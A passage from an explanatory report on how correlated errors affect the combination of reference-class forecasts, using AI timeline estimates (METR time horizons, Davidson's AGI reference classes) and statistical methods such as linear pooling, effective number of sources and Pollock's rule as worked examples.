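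- In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave 4 and 4.5 months.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*
- The AI company Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*.

These three estimates all rest on METR's measurements, so they don't independently confirm one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they revised their earlier figure of 5.5 months because they had further analysed the existing data points, METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, and newly tested models had kept up the fast trend since 2024. AISI fitted its own curve to METR's results at 80% reliability, leaving out one recent model, Claude Mythos Preview. Including it lowers the figure to 4 months. Anthropic cites METR's measure as its basis in a footnote.

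METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting the trend a year later changes the estimate by more than the three organisations' estimates differ from one another. Their agreement shows that they interpret the same data in similar ways, but it is weak evidence that the data are right. If METR's tasks favour recent models, all three estimates are too short.

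AISI also made its own measurements on cybersecurity tasks, and in February 2026 it estimated that the horizon on them had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, although two later models were well above the trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

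| Estimate | Doubling time | Tasks | Source of the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4 and 4.5 months | software | METR |
| AISI, fit to METR's results | 4.2 months | software | METR |
| Anthropic | roughly 4 months | software | METR |
| AISI, own tasks | 4.7 months | cybersecurity | AISI |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | cybersecurity | Lyptus Research |

So one set of measurements supports the four-month figure for software, or three if cybersecurity counts as evidence on the same question. Even those three are not fully independent, because Lyptus used METR's method, AISI used a similar one, and AISI describes its selection of models as only slightly different from METR's. If AI companies train their models on problems that resemble these tests, all three sets will exaggerate progress.

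METR's revision of its task set is an example of shared members. METR removed 15 of the 170 old tasks and added 73, so the new set has 228 tasks, 155 of which were in the old one. The formula gives 155/√(170 × 228) = 0.79. METR also changed the description or human time estimate of 53 tasks, and counting those as new lowers the figure to 0.52. These numbers are rough because the formula is for simple averages, whereas METR fits a curve. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval. But METR pointed out that this interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two sets overlap substantially. The agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

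### Shared selection

A reference class usually contains the cases that people remember. For example, the data behind Davidson's class of mathematical conjectures come from AI Impacts, which listed conjectures it found on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020 (*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, 2020). AI Impacts reports that half of the conjectures people remember as notable take longer than about 100 years to resolve, and warns that various biases probably distort this result.

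The direction of the distortion is hard to guess. A conjecture proved within a month rarely becomes famous as an open problem, so the list probably has too few quick successes, which would make the typical wait look too long. But the list also leaves out unsolved conjectures that people forgot, which would make the wait look too short.

The bias in Davidson's list of 11 successes is clearer. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. If experts in 1900 thought a technology feasible and nobody has built it since, it would fit that definition but couldn't appear on a list of successes.

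Two classes with selection bias have correlated errors if the same process selected the cases in both. For example, a forecaster who takes famous inventions and famous engineering projects from the same encyclopedia will tend to miss the failures in both. But if selecting for fame removes slow cases from one class and quick cases from the other, the errors go in opposite directions and partly cancel. The forecaster therefore needs to work out which cases are missing from each class, because knowing that both are biased by fame isn't enough to tell whether their errors cancel.

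### A shared mismatch with the target

Reference classes can have complete, accurate and separate records and still all differ from the new case in the same way. Suppose the four classes in the running example contain only machines designed before simulation software existed, and that the software halves the design time. All four centres are then too late. Adding thousands more old machines would make each centre more precise but would not correct this error.

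Davidson's reference classes show how one assumption can move every estimate. Because the number of researchers was growing quickly, defining trials by researchers' work instead of calendar years doubled his central estimate for AGI by 2036, and raised his low estimate from 1% to 2% and his high one from 9% to 15%. An error in the unit of effort would therefore shift all the estimates together, whichever reference class supplied the first-trial probability.

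This kind of error is probably the most serious for forecasts of something new. It comes from the ways the new thing differs from past cases, so past cases are a poor guide to how large the error is.

### One forecaster choosing every class

The forecaster is often a shared source of error too. A person who picks all the classes, decides which cases belong to them and judges their relevance may bring the same assumptions to each. Davidson said he used his four classes because he could derive meaningful limits from them, and didn't claim they were the most relevant. His mix of high and low classes guards against a lopsided choice but depends on his own sense of what counts as high or low. He wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities the classes reviewers proposed would have given.

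Davidson also wrote that he sometimes used judgements about what probability of AGI is reasonable to constrain his model's inputs. This is a sensible way to catch absurd inputs. But if a forecaster checks several reference classes against the same prior view of the answer, the classes will tend to agree with that view, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

The effect is visible in a forecast of the first "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two models. One extended METR's trend in time horizons. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and estimated how long it would take to close the remaining gaps. It also used the horizon's doubling time to calculate how long the largest gap would take. Lifland's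 median was 2027 with the trend model and 2028 with the other, while Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. Forecasters from FutureSearch, who filled in the second model with their own judgements, got 2032, so changing the forecaster made more difference than changing the model.

A month later Lifland revised both models in response to feedback, and both medians moved two years later, to 2029 and 2030. This suggests that the original versions shared much of their error. Lifland and Jurkovic did sample the gap sizes within the second model with a positive correlation, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too. The same reasoning applies between the two models.

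### The overlaps among Davidson's classes

The following table covers the six pairs that the four classes form. Davidson did not assess how the errors in each pair are related, so the table is this report's analysis of his published arguments. For the two classes that gave only upper bounds, "error" means the error in whatever central figure a forecaster would derive from the bound.

| Pair of classes | Cases in common | Selection or judgement in common | Likely error correlation |
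|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies; high-impact technologies under development in 2020 | none between the two lists, though the definitions overlap | how often research fields achieve their aims | high |
| Transformative technologies; high-impact technologies under development in 2020 | none, since one list is of past events | how often technologies with very large effects arrive | fairly high |
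| Ambitious technologies; transformative technologies | two at most | both lists consist of remembered successes | moderate |
| Ambitious technologies; mathematical conjectures | none | fame shapes both lists, perhaps in opposite directions | low, possibly negative |
| Transformative technologies; mathematical conjectures | none | little | low |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020; mathematical conjectures | none | little | low |

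The classes of ambitious technologies and technologies under development in 2020 overlap, although the first list has only completed successes and the second only unfinished projects. A complete class of ambitious technologies would also include unfinished projects, some of which are on the second list. AGI itself fits both definitions. For both classes, Davidson also relied on a judgement about how often research fields succeed. If fields succeed more often than he thought, both figures are too low, and if AGI is much harder than the other goals of such fields, both are too high.

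The class of transformative technologies is similarly linked to the class of 2020 projects. Davidson judged how many of those projects would succeed within a decade, and anyone making that judgment will have in mind how rarely technologies have changed society, which is also the evidence for the transformative-technology class. Both limits also assume that a technology's impact indicates its difficulty. Davidson believed it did, but if AGI turns out to be easier than its impact implies, both limits are too strict.

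Even if both of Davidson's transformative events were among his 11 successful ambitious technologies, the members formula would give a correlation from shared members of only 2/√(2 × 11) = 0.43. He didn't average waiting times in either class, so this is a rough ceiling on one source of correlation. He also reasons differently about the two classes, starting from the success of research fields for ambitious technologies and from the rarity of transformations for transformative ones.

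The mathematical conjectures are the most independent of the four classes. They include no technologies, and their figure comes from data another group collected. Davidson rated them least informative because he doubted that proving a conjecture resembles developing AGI. More independent classes are often less informative, because whatever sets them apart from the other classes often sets them apart from the case too. But classes that are relevant to a case for the same reason will all mislead if that reason is wrong.

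All six pairs also share the mismatch over calendar years and Davidson himself, so the last column describes what each pair shares beyond these two things.

### Measured correlations between experts

Measuring how correlated errors are requires many questions with known answers, which someone forecasting a single date doesn't have. In *Expert aggregation with dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) examined 28 expert panels from studies by Delft University of Technology, in which experts had answered some questions whose true values the researchers knew. For each of these questions, Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median estimate was above or below the true value, then calculated how often experts erred on the same side.

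In a study for American and European nuclear authorities, a panel of eight experts answered 23 questions about how material disperses after a release. The average correlation between two experts was about 0.55, and pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. On 10 of the questions, all eight experts guessed too high or all eight guessed too low. If they had been independent, with the same individual tendencies to guess high or low, this would have happened on fewer than one question in 23. In a panel of five property investment managers forecasting office rents, the average correlation was 0.32.

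Kallen and Cooke also tested each panel for independence, and 12 of the 26 panels with a result failed at the 5% level. They thought this might be weaker evidence of dependence than many would expect, but noticed that the failures were concentrated in panels with many questions. In their table, 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 questions failed, compared with 1 of the 14 with fewer. A test with eight or ten questions can easily miss a moderate correlation, so dependence was probably common in the panels with fewer questions too.

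These numbers are only a rough guide to how correlated reference classes are, because experts share textbooks, colleagues and methods in a way that lists of past projects do not. They also leave out one kind of shared error. All eight dispersion experts guessed too low more often than too high, but calculating a correlation coefficient subtracts each expert's own average, so a bias that is constant across questions doesn't affect the result. That bias still matters to someone forecasting a single date, because it harms the forecast as much as any other shared error.

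## When correlation makes the combined distribution too narrow

The combined distribution will be too narrow if the calculation treats reference classes that share an error as independent, because it counts some of the same evidence more than once. With four classes, for example, it divides the error variance of a single class by four. A linear pool instead includes the whole between-class variance, however many classes there are, and this may be too little to cover the shared error or more than enough. Which of these holds depends on the error correlation ρ, and a simple model gives the value of ρ at which the linear pool has the right width.

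### A model of the shared error

In the model that defines ρ, each class centre equals the correct centre μ plus a shared error s and an own error uᵢ. Let τ² be the variance of the total error in a class centre. The shared error then has variance ρτ², and each own error has variance (1 − ρ)τ². Suppose that the own errors are independent, that all k classes get equal weight, and that the forecaster has a flat prior on μ, which treats every value as equally plausible before seeing the classes.

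Averaging the centres reduces the own errors but leaves the shared error as it was:

error variance of the average = ρτ² + (1 − ρ)τ²/k

The forecaster doesn't know τ² and has to estimate it from the distances between the class centres. The sample variance S², which is the sum of the squared distances from the average divided by k − 1, is 106.7 in the running example. Because the shared error cancels out of these distances, S² estimates only the variance of the own errors, (1 − ρ)τ². Dividing S² by 1 − ρ therefore gives an estimate of τ². Putting that estimate into the formula above gives

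error variance of the average = S²[ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/k]

With a flat prior, this is also the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about μ. Individual outcomes vary around μ with the within-class variance of 144, so the total variance is the sum of the two. At ρ = 0.5, for example, the bracket is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the error variance is 133, the total variance is 277, and the standard deviation is 16.7 years.

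The table is this report's own calculation for the running example. It uses a normal curve for the total, except in the last row.

| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Total standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 13.1 years | 15 to 49 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 53 | 14.0 years | 14 to 50 | 6% |
| 1/3 | 80 | 15.0 years | 13 to 51 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 16.7 years | 11 to 53 | 9% |
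| 0.8 | 453 | 24.4 years | 1 to 63 | 18% |
| Linear pool, at any ρ | (between-class variance: 80) | 15.0 years | 13 to 51 | 7% |

The linear pool is too wide when ρ is below one third and too narrow when ρ is above it. The error is small over a fairly broad range. At ρ = 0.2 the pool's standard deviation is 7% too large, and at 0.5 it is 10% too small. At 0.8 it is almost 40% too small, and the chance of the event by year 10 is 18% instead of 7%. (A normal curve this wide also puts nearly a tenth of its probability on dates that have already passed, so the last few figures for ρ = 0.8 are rough.)

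To find the threshold for any number of classes, note that the between-class variance in the linear pool is S²(k − 1)/k, because it divides the squared distances by k instead of k − 1. Setting this equal to the error variance of the average gives ρ/(1 − ρ) = (k − 2)/k, and so

threshold for ρ = (k − 2)/(2k − 2)

The linear pool is too narrow when the correlation between the classes' errors exceeds a threshold. This threshold is 0 for two classes, 0.25 for three, 1/3 for four and 0.43 for eight, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of classes grows. Any positive correlation therefore makes the pool too narrow with two classes, while with many classes it is too narrow only if more than about half of the error variance is shared.

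These thresholds treat S² as an exact measure of the own errors, but four centres are too few to measure a variance well. An 80% confidence interval for the own-error variance runs from about 51 to 548, or a typical own error of 7 to 23 years. The usual remedy is to give the unknown variance a vague prior, which with four classes triples the error variance in every row of the table. Even at ρ = 0, the total variance is then 144 + 80 = 224, the same as the linear pool's, so the threshold falls from one third to zero. For eight classes it falls from 0.43 to 0.33. Most of the extra variance comes from unlikely, extreme values, and the 80% interval at ρ = 0, about year 14 to year 50, is still slightly narrower than the pool's. Even so, one third is a generous threshold for a forecaster with only a few classes.

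The calculation assumes that the weights measure trust in noisy estimates of one true centre. If they are instead the probabilities that each class is the right one, and the list of classes is complete, then one of the centres is exactly right and there is no shared error to allow for. But suppose one class would be right if a database hadn't dated every project too late, and the forecaster thinks this bias has a standard deviation of 6 years. The bias adds 36 to the linear pool's variance of 224, which raises the standard deviation from 15.0 to 16.1 years. Under this interpretation, the pool's variance includes no allowance for shared error, so any shared error makes the pool too narrow.

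### The effective number of classes

In the 1980s, decision analysts worked out how dependence affects an average, mainly for expert forecasts. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model for merging distributions from sources whose errors may be correlated. He found that when the errors are normally distributed, the merged distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. In the running example, the error variance of the average is 17 times as large at ρ = 0.8 as at ρ = 0.

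Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would be worth as much as a given set of dependent ones. If all k sources are equally precise and every pair has the same error correlation, the answer is

effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the model above, the error variance of the average is τ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while n independent classes would have an error variance of τ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula for the effective number. Four classes are equivalent to 2 independent ones at ρ = 1/3, 1.6 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.8. Adding more classes of the same kind can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ. If half of the error variance is shared (ρ = 0.5), a hundred classes are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler described such upper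 limits as "remarkably low".

The effective number n also gives a simpler version of the threshold. The linear pool is too narrow when n is less than 2, meaning the classes are worth fewer than two independent ones. The error variance of a single class centre, τ², is on average the sum of the error variance of the average, τ²/n, and the between-class variance, which is therefore τ² − τ²/n. The linear pool uses the between-class variance where it should use the error variance of the average. Whatever the number of classes, the two are equal only when n = 2, and the between-class variance is smaller when n is less than 2.

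Because the limit is so low, the choice of the next class matters more than the number of classes. Suppose a forecaster has four classes with ρ = 0.5, equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. A fifth class with the same correlation raises the effective number to 1.67. A fifth class that is just as precise but has an independent error raises it to 2.6, if the forecaster gives it appropriately more weight. Robin Hogarth reached a similar conclusion about experts in 1978. According to Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, he showed that adding people who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding those with the best individual records. But if the more independent reference class is also less relevant, its own error can be large enough to cancel the benefit.

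Broomell and Budescu also collected correlations between experts from earlier research. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, had an average correlation of 0.60. Other figures range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The *Time* figure is the correlation between the forecasts themselves, which can be much higher than ρ, the correlation between their errors. Two people who both forecast well will give high numbers in good years and low numbers in bad ones, so their forecasts will be strongly correlated even if their errors are independent. Using 0.60 as ρ would make the thirteen people equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters, which may be too low.

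### Estimating the correlation

The class centres by themselves contain no information about ρ. Here are three possible explanations of the centres in the running example:

| Variance of each own error | Variance of the shared error | ρ | Expected sample variance S² | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 0 | 0 | 107 | 27 |
| 107 | 107 | 0.5 | 107 | 133 |
| 107 | 427 | 0.8 | 107 | 453 |

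All three imply the same expected distances between the centres. They differ only in how far the whole group is likely to lie from the correct centre, μ, which nobody knows. If the group is centred on 32 years, μ could be 32 with no shared error, or 42 with a shared error of −10.

The forecaster therefore needs evidence from outside the set of classes, such as a record of how far class averages missed in earlier cases. Suppose that in comparable past forecasts, class averages were typically off by 16 years, so that τ² is 256. Subtracting the own-error variance of 107 leaves 149 for the shared error, which makes ρ about 0.58. This method requires past cases in which the same kinds of class were applied to the same kind of question, and someone forecasting a new technology may have none.

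Measurements on experts give a rough idea of plausible correlations. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts had given their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 586 quantities with known true values. He recorded where the true value fell in each expert's distribution and correlated those positions between experts. The average correlation was 0.39. He warned against correlating the forecasts themselves, which would move together just because the quantities differ in size. Every expert will forecast a large number for the volume of a volcanic eruption and a small one for a lava dome's weekly growth.

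With ρ = 0.39, the standard deviation in the running example would be 15.5 years. The average correlations that Kallen and Cooke found for property managers (0.32) and dispersion experts (0.55) would give 14.9 and 17.4 years. These values fall on both sides of the threshold for four classes but fairly close to it, so the linear pool would be roughly right for all three. However, these correlations leave out constant biases, so they are more likely to understate the shared error in a single forecast than to overstate it.

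In *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast*, Magnus and Vasnev (2023) studied the Bank of Japan and the European Central Bank, and argued that combined forecasts are so often misleadingly precise because forecasters ignore positive correlation. To get credible bands around the combined forecast, they had to estimate the correlation from past forecasts or impose a fixed value above 0.7. They also showed that with three or more forecasts, the estimated variance grows without limit as the correlation rises. The formula for reference classes has the same property, because ρ/(1 − ρ) also grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

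At ρ = 0.7, the running example has a standard deviation of 20.5 years and an 80% interval from year 6 to year 58, which is much wider than the linear pool's. It is hard to know whether 0.7 suits reference classes. Economists forecasting the same economy over the same period see mostly the same data, and an unexpected event such as an oil shock makes them all wrong together. The four reference classes may have less in common, but they can still all differ from the target in the same way.

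### Why a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

These results appear to contradict Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem that a linear pool of forecasts that each have the right width is too wide. The theorem makes no exception for correlated forecasts, so it seems to rule out a combined distribution that is too narrow.

Gneiting and Ranjan measure width by the variance of the probabilities that forecasts gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. Over many calibrated forecasts, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The variance is lower when forecasts are too wide, because the true outcomes fall near the middle too often, and higher when forecasts are too narrow, because the true outcomes fall in the tails too often. By this measure, a linear pool is always at least as wide as its narrowest component. A linear pool can therefore be too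 narrow only if at least one of its component forecasts already is, so correlation alone can't make it too narrow.

Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, calculated the size of the effect. Their term "disagreement" corresponds to the between-class variance. In any single case, the weighted average of the individual squared errors equals the squared error of the combined mean plus the disagreement. This is simple algebra and doesn't depend on any correlation. Now suppose each forecast's stated variance is right, in the sense that it equals the average squared error of that forecast's mean. Then

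- the average squared error of the combined mean is the average stated variance minus the expected disagreement;
- the expected variance of the linear pool is the average stated variance plus the expected disagreement.

The linear pool's variance is therefore too large by twice the expected disagreement. In the earlier example of the building project with a legal delay and a technical delay, each forecaster's variance was 100 and the expected disagreement was 50, so the pool's variance was 150 and the average's mean squared error was 50.

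Even strongly correlated errors don't stop the linear pool from being too wide, as a small change to that example shows. Suppose bad weather can also delay the project, with a standard deviation of 20 months, and neither forecaster knows anything about the weather. Each forecaster gives a calibrated forecast with a variance of 100 + 400 = 500. The weather accounts for 400 of that, so ρ is 0.8. The linear pool has a variance of 550, but the average of the two means has a mean squared error of 450. The pool's variance is still 100 too large because both forecasters have already allowed for the weather in their own distributions.

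If both forecasters had forgotten about the weather, each would have given a variance of 100. The linear pool would then have a variance of 150, while the mean squared error would still be 450. The pool is far too narrow because neither forecaster included the shared risk. Correlation matters because it determines how much of the missing variance reappears as disagreement between their means. A risk that affected only one forecaster would have pushed the means apart and widened the pool, but the weather leaves the distance between them unchanged.

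Reference classes are usually like the forecasters who forgot the weather. Their within-class variance of 144 doesn't include τ², the variance of the error in the class centre. For one class to be a calibrated forecast of the new machine, its variance would have to be 144 + τ². The table applies both assumptions to the running example:

| ρ | Variance one class needs to be calibrated | Correct variance of the combination | Linear pool of the classes as they stand | Linear pool of calibrated classes |
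|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | 171 | 224 | 331 |
| 1/3 | 304 | 224 | 224 | 384 |
| 0.5 | 357 | 277 | 224 | 437 |
| 0.8 | 677 | 597 | 224 | 757 |

If the forecaster widens each class to make it calibrated before pooling, the linear pool's variance is too large by 160 in every row. This is twice the between-class variance of 80, which matches Knüppel and Krüger's result. If the forecaster pools the classes without widening them, the pool may be too wide or too narrow, depending on ρ. The two sets of results are therefore consistent, and differ in whether the individual distributions already allow for their own errors.

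Knüppel and Krüger note that their result depends on this assumption, and that the excess shrinks and can become negative if the individual variances are too small. They think the assumption is especially reasonable when each forecast comes from a statistical model fitted to the quantity it predicts. An economist's inflation model is one example, since its past errors show how wrong it tends to be about inflation. A reference class of old machines has no record of predicting new machines of this kind, so the forecaster can't rely on its variance in the same way.

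Some forecasters first widen each class's distribution because they doubt its relevance. Linear pooling can then count the same doubt twice. In the row for ρ = 0.5, the correct variance is the calibrated variance of 357 minus the between-class variance of 80, but a linear pool would add the 80.

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng had already modeled the relation between disagreement and shared errors in 2010. In their model, each forecaster's error is the sum of a shock common to all forecasters and an individual error. A single forecaster's uncertainty is then the variance of the common shock plus the expected disagreement. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement alone leaves out the common shock, which corresponds to the shared error s. According to Knüppel and Krüger, this model leads to a result similar to theirs, and to the same formula in some cases, such as when there are very many equally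 weighted forecasters. The individual errors then average out, so only the common shock remains in the combined forecast's error.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Knüppel and Krüger have a second objection to the linear pool, which applies even if its variance is right on average. A good measure of uncertainty should be larger when the error is likely to be larger, but they proved that disagreement can be completely uncorrelated with the squared error. This happens when the means and the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, the means are right on average, and the weights minimise the error of the combined mean.

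This follows from the shared-error model, in which the error of the average is s plus the average of the classes' own errors. The distance of one centre from the average depends only on how that centre's own error differs from the average own error. When all classes are equally precise and the errors are normal, this difference is independent of both s and the average own error. A forecaster who already knew τ² and ρ should therefore use the same variance whether four centres lie close together or far apart.

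Because of this, Knüppel and Krüger recommend moving every distribution to the combined mean before averaging, which removes the disagreement. Their method, the centered linear pool, did better than the ordinary pool in simulations and in an application to inflation. Knüppel and Krüger (2019), a discussion paper with the same title, reported the same for stock returns. But the method would be a poor choice for reference classes that nobody has widened. In the running example it gives a variance of 144, which does not account for error in the centre. The correct variance is 171 even if the classes are fully independent.

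A better argument for using the distances between reference classes is that the forecaster doesn't know τ², and S² is at least some evidence about it. According to the 2019 paper, this can work when the general level of uncertainty changes from one period to the next, so that in some periods all forecasts become less reliable and also move further apart. With a very large number of unbiased, equally weighted forecasts, disagreement then becomes an almost perfect indicator of the level of uncertainty. In Knüppel and Krüger's calculations, the link was weak when there were few forecasts and the level of uncertainty varied little. Four classes are very few, but questions about dates vary enormously in difficulty, from the opening of the next metro line to the invention of a new kind of machine, so the distances between classes probably do carry some information about how hard the question is.

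Using S² in this way can make the combined distribution too narrow when the classes agree. Suppose the four centres were 30, 31, 33 and 34 years instead of 20, 28, 36 and 44. The average is still 32, but S² is only 3.3, and the linear pool's standard deviation falls to 12.1 years. Keeping ρ at 0.5 hardly changes this, because the formula multiplies S² by 1.25 and gives an error variance of 4. The calculation assumes that the shared error is no larger than the classes' own errors, so when close agreement makes the own errors look tiny, the estimate of the shared error is tiny too.

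That is usually a bad assumption. If all the past machines predate simulation software, similar timelines among them don't reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about the software's effect. Suppose this uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 years. In the original example, ρ is then 0.48 and the total standard deviation is 16.5 years. When the centres agree closely, ρ is 0.97 and the total standard deviation is 15.6 years, well above the pool's 12.1. It is therefore safer to estimate how many years the whole group of classes could be wrong by than to apply one value of ρ to every set of classes.

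Cooke's panels give some evidence on whether agreement is a good sign, although he measured a different kind of agreement. He counted two experts as agreeing on a question if their 90% intervals both contained the true value or both missed it. Over all 40 panels, the average rank correlation between agreement and calibration was −0.08, but the relationship varied by panel. In panels that were well calibrated on the whole, the experts who agreed most with the others tended to be better calibrated, while in badly calibrated panels they tended to be worse. Cooke could tell these panels apart because he had the true values. A forecaster whose four classes all point to the early 2050s does not yet have the true value, and so cannot tell in this way whether their agreement is a good sign.

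## Multiplying the evidence of several reference classes

If three reference classes each give an event a 30% chance of happening by some year, any average of them is 30%, which may be far too low. Suppose only 10% of all projects succeed that quickly, and the new project has three unrelated features, each associated with a 30% success rate in the past. A project with all three should have a better chance than one with only one of them. Some methods therefore treat each class as separate evidence and multiply the evidence together. These methods apply to yes-or-no questions ("will it happen by year X?"), and correlation affects them even more than it affects averages.

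### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1/9, a 30% chance is 3/7, and an even chance is 1. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Bayes' rule is simplest in this form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't.

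Here the evidence is that the new case belongs to a certain class. In a hypothetical register of 100,000 past projects, 10,000 succeeded within 30 years, so the base rate is 10%. One class in the register has 10,000 projects, of which 3,000 succeeded. It contains 30% of the successes but only 7.8% of the failures (7,000 out of 90,000). The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.078, or about 3.9, which raises the odds of success from 1/9 to 3/7. In general, the likelihood ratio is the odds in the class divided by the base odds.

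### Pollock's rule

Now suppose the new project also belongs to another class, and nobody has counted the projects that are in both. Reichenbach thought that nothing could be inferred in this situation. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, disagreed. If the base rate is a and the two classes have success rates r and s, his estimate for a case that belongs to both is

Y = rs(1 − a)/(a(1 − r − s) + rs)

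The formula is easier to understand in odds. Subtracting Y from 1 leaves a(1 − r)(1 − s) over the same denominator, so

Y/(1 − Y) = [r/(1 − r)] × [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [a/(1 − a)]

The rule multiplies the odds in the two classes and divides by the base odds, because otherwise the base rate would count twice. This is the same as starting from the base odds and applying both likelihood ratios. A forecaster can add a third class by repeating the step, and can take the classes in any order.

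The result is exactly right if membership of one class is independent of membership of the other among the successes, and also among the failures. The classes can still overlap in the register as a whole more than chance would predict. In Pollock's example, two sensors tend to go off together, but only because the same event sets off both.

If a project belongs to three classes that each have a 30% success rate, its chance of success depends on how the classes overlap. If they meet Pollock's conditions, 2.7% of the successes (0.30 cubed), or 270 projects, are in all three, along with only about 42 of the 90,000 failures. A project in all three therefore has a success rate of 270/312, or 86%. But if the three classes are three descriptions of the same 10,000 projects, belonging to all of them is no more informative than belonging to one, and the success rate is still 30%. The linear pool gives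 30% in both cases.

The 86% also depends on the three success rates describing three different features. A patient who tests positive on three unrelated tests has three pieces of evidence of illness. If the patient instead tests positive on one test whose reliability three laboratories have estimated, that is one piece of evidence, and the laboratories' agreement only makes its strength more certain. There is no reason to multiply their estimates, even if their errors are completely independent. Reference classes for a new technology are often more like the laboratories' estimates, because each is a rough guide to the same unknown, how long something this difficult takes.

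Pollock argued that it is reasonable to expect independence until there is evidence against it. His reason was a proof that, in a very large population, almost all combinations of classes with given sizes and success rates come close to meeting his conditions. But forecasters don't pick classes at random, and they often have evidence against independence, such as shared members or a shared data source. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* adds that Pollock's argument produces too much certainty. If two classes have rates of 40% and 60% and the base rate is 50%, it implies that we should be almost sure the rate in their overlap is very close to 50%.

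### The base rate

The same forecasts can combine into a higher or lower probability depending on the base rate. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, both found evidence against the event, and their combined estimate should be 10%. If they started from 10%, both found evidence for it, and their combined estimate should be 50%.

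Here is what Pollock's rule gives for three independent classes at 30%:

| Base rate | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 7% |

Pollock himself seems to have made a mistake on this point. He described a patient whose symptoms suggest a 60% chance of a disease. One test alone would raise that to 70%, and another alone would raise it to 75%. He gave the combined probability as 87.5%, but his formula gives 82%. It would give 87.5% if the base rate were 50%.

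Using 50% as the base rate for every question amounts to ignoring the actual base rate. According to Pollock, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern told him that this is equivalent to Dempster's rule, a method of combining evidence from the theory of belief functions. Pollock objected with the example of a disease that has a base rate of 10% and two tests, where a positive result on either test alone implies a 40% chance of disease. Two positive results should raise the chance further, and Pollock's rule gives 80%. With 50% as the base rate, the answer is 31%, so the second positive result lowers the estimated chance of disease.

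Thorn nevertheless defends the version without a base rate. He pairs every member of one class with every member of the other, keeps the pairs in which both succeeded or both failed, and calculates the proportion in which both succeeded. For classes with rates of 60% and 70%, that proportion is 78%. A new case that belongs to both classes, paired with itself, must be one of the pairs he keeps. The count is correct, but nearly all the pairs he keeps consist of two different cases, and it is unclear why they should be a good guide to a single case that belongs to both classes.

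Thorn's criticism of Pollock is stronger. If the base rate is the share of all objects that have some property, it will usually be tiny, and Pollock's rule then gives extreme answers. For example, it combines two classes with rates of 50% and a base rate of 1% into a probability of 99%. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing a narrower population, as Pollock did by starting from people with the patient's symptoms. But choosing that population is another reference class problem. The population for a new machine could be all machines, all goals of serious research fields, or everything that inventors have ever proposed, which nobody has a list of.

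The running example is just as sensitive to the base rate. Pollock's rule combines the four classes' chances of the event within 30 years into about 24% with a base rate of 50%, 52% with a base rate of 40%, and 80% with a base rate of 30%. The linear pool, which doesn't use a base rate, gives 45%.

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng gave a more cautious answer, which Thorn compares with his own. They concluded only that the probability lies between the rates in the two classes. Applied to three classes at 30%, this gives exactly 30%, so separate pieces of evidence never reinforce each other under their approach.

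### The geometric mean of odds and extremizing

Another method is to multiply the odds and then take a root. With k forecasts, the geometric mean of the odds is

G = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₖ)^(1/k)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds (log odds). Three forecasts of 30% give 30%. In the running example, the method gives a 43% chance by year 30, close to the linear pool, but only 3% by year 10, less than half the linear pool's figure.

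Like the linear pool, the geometric mean always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast. It therefore can't reach 86% from three forecasts of 30%. Extremizing removes this limit by pushing the average further from a starting point. If O_a is the odds at the starting point, usually an even chance or the base rate, then

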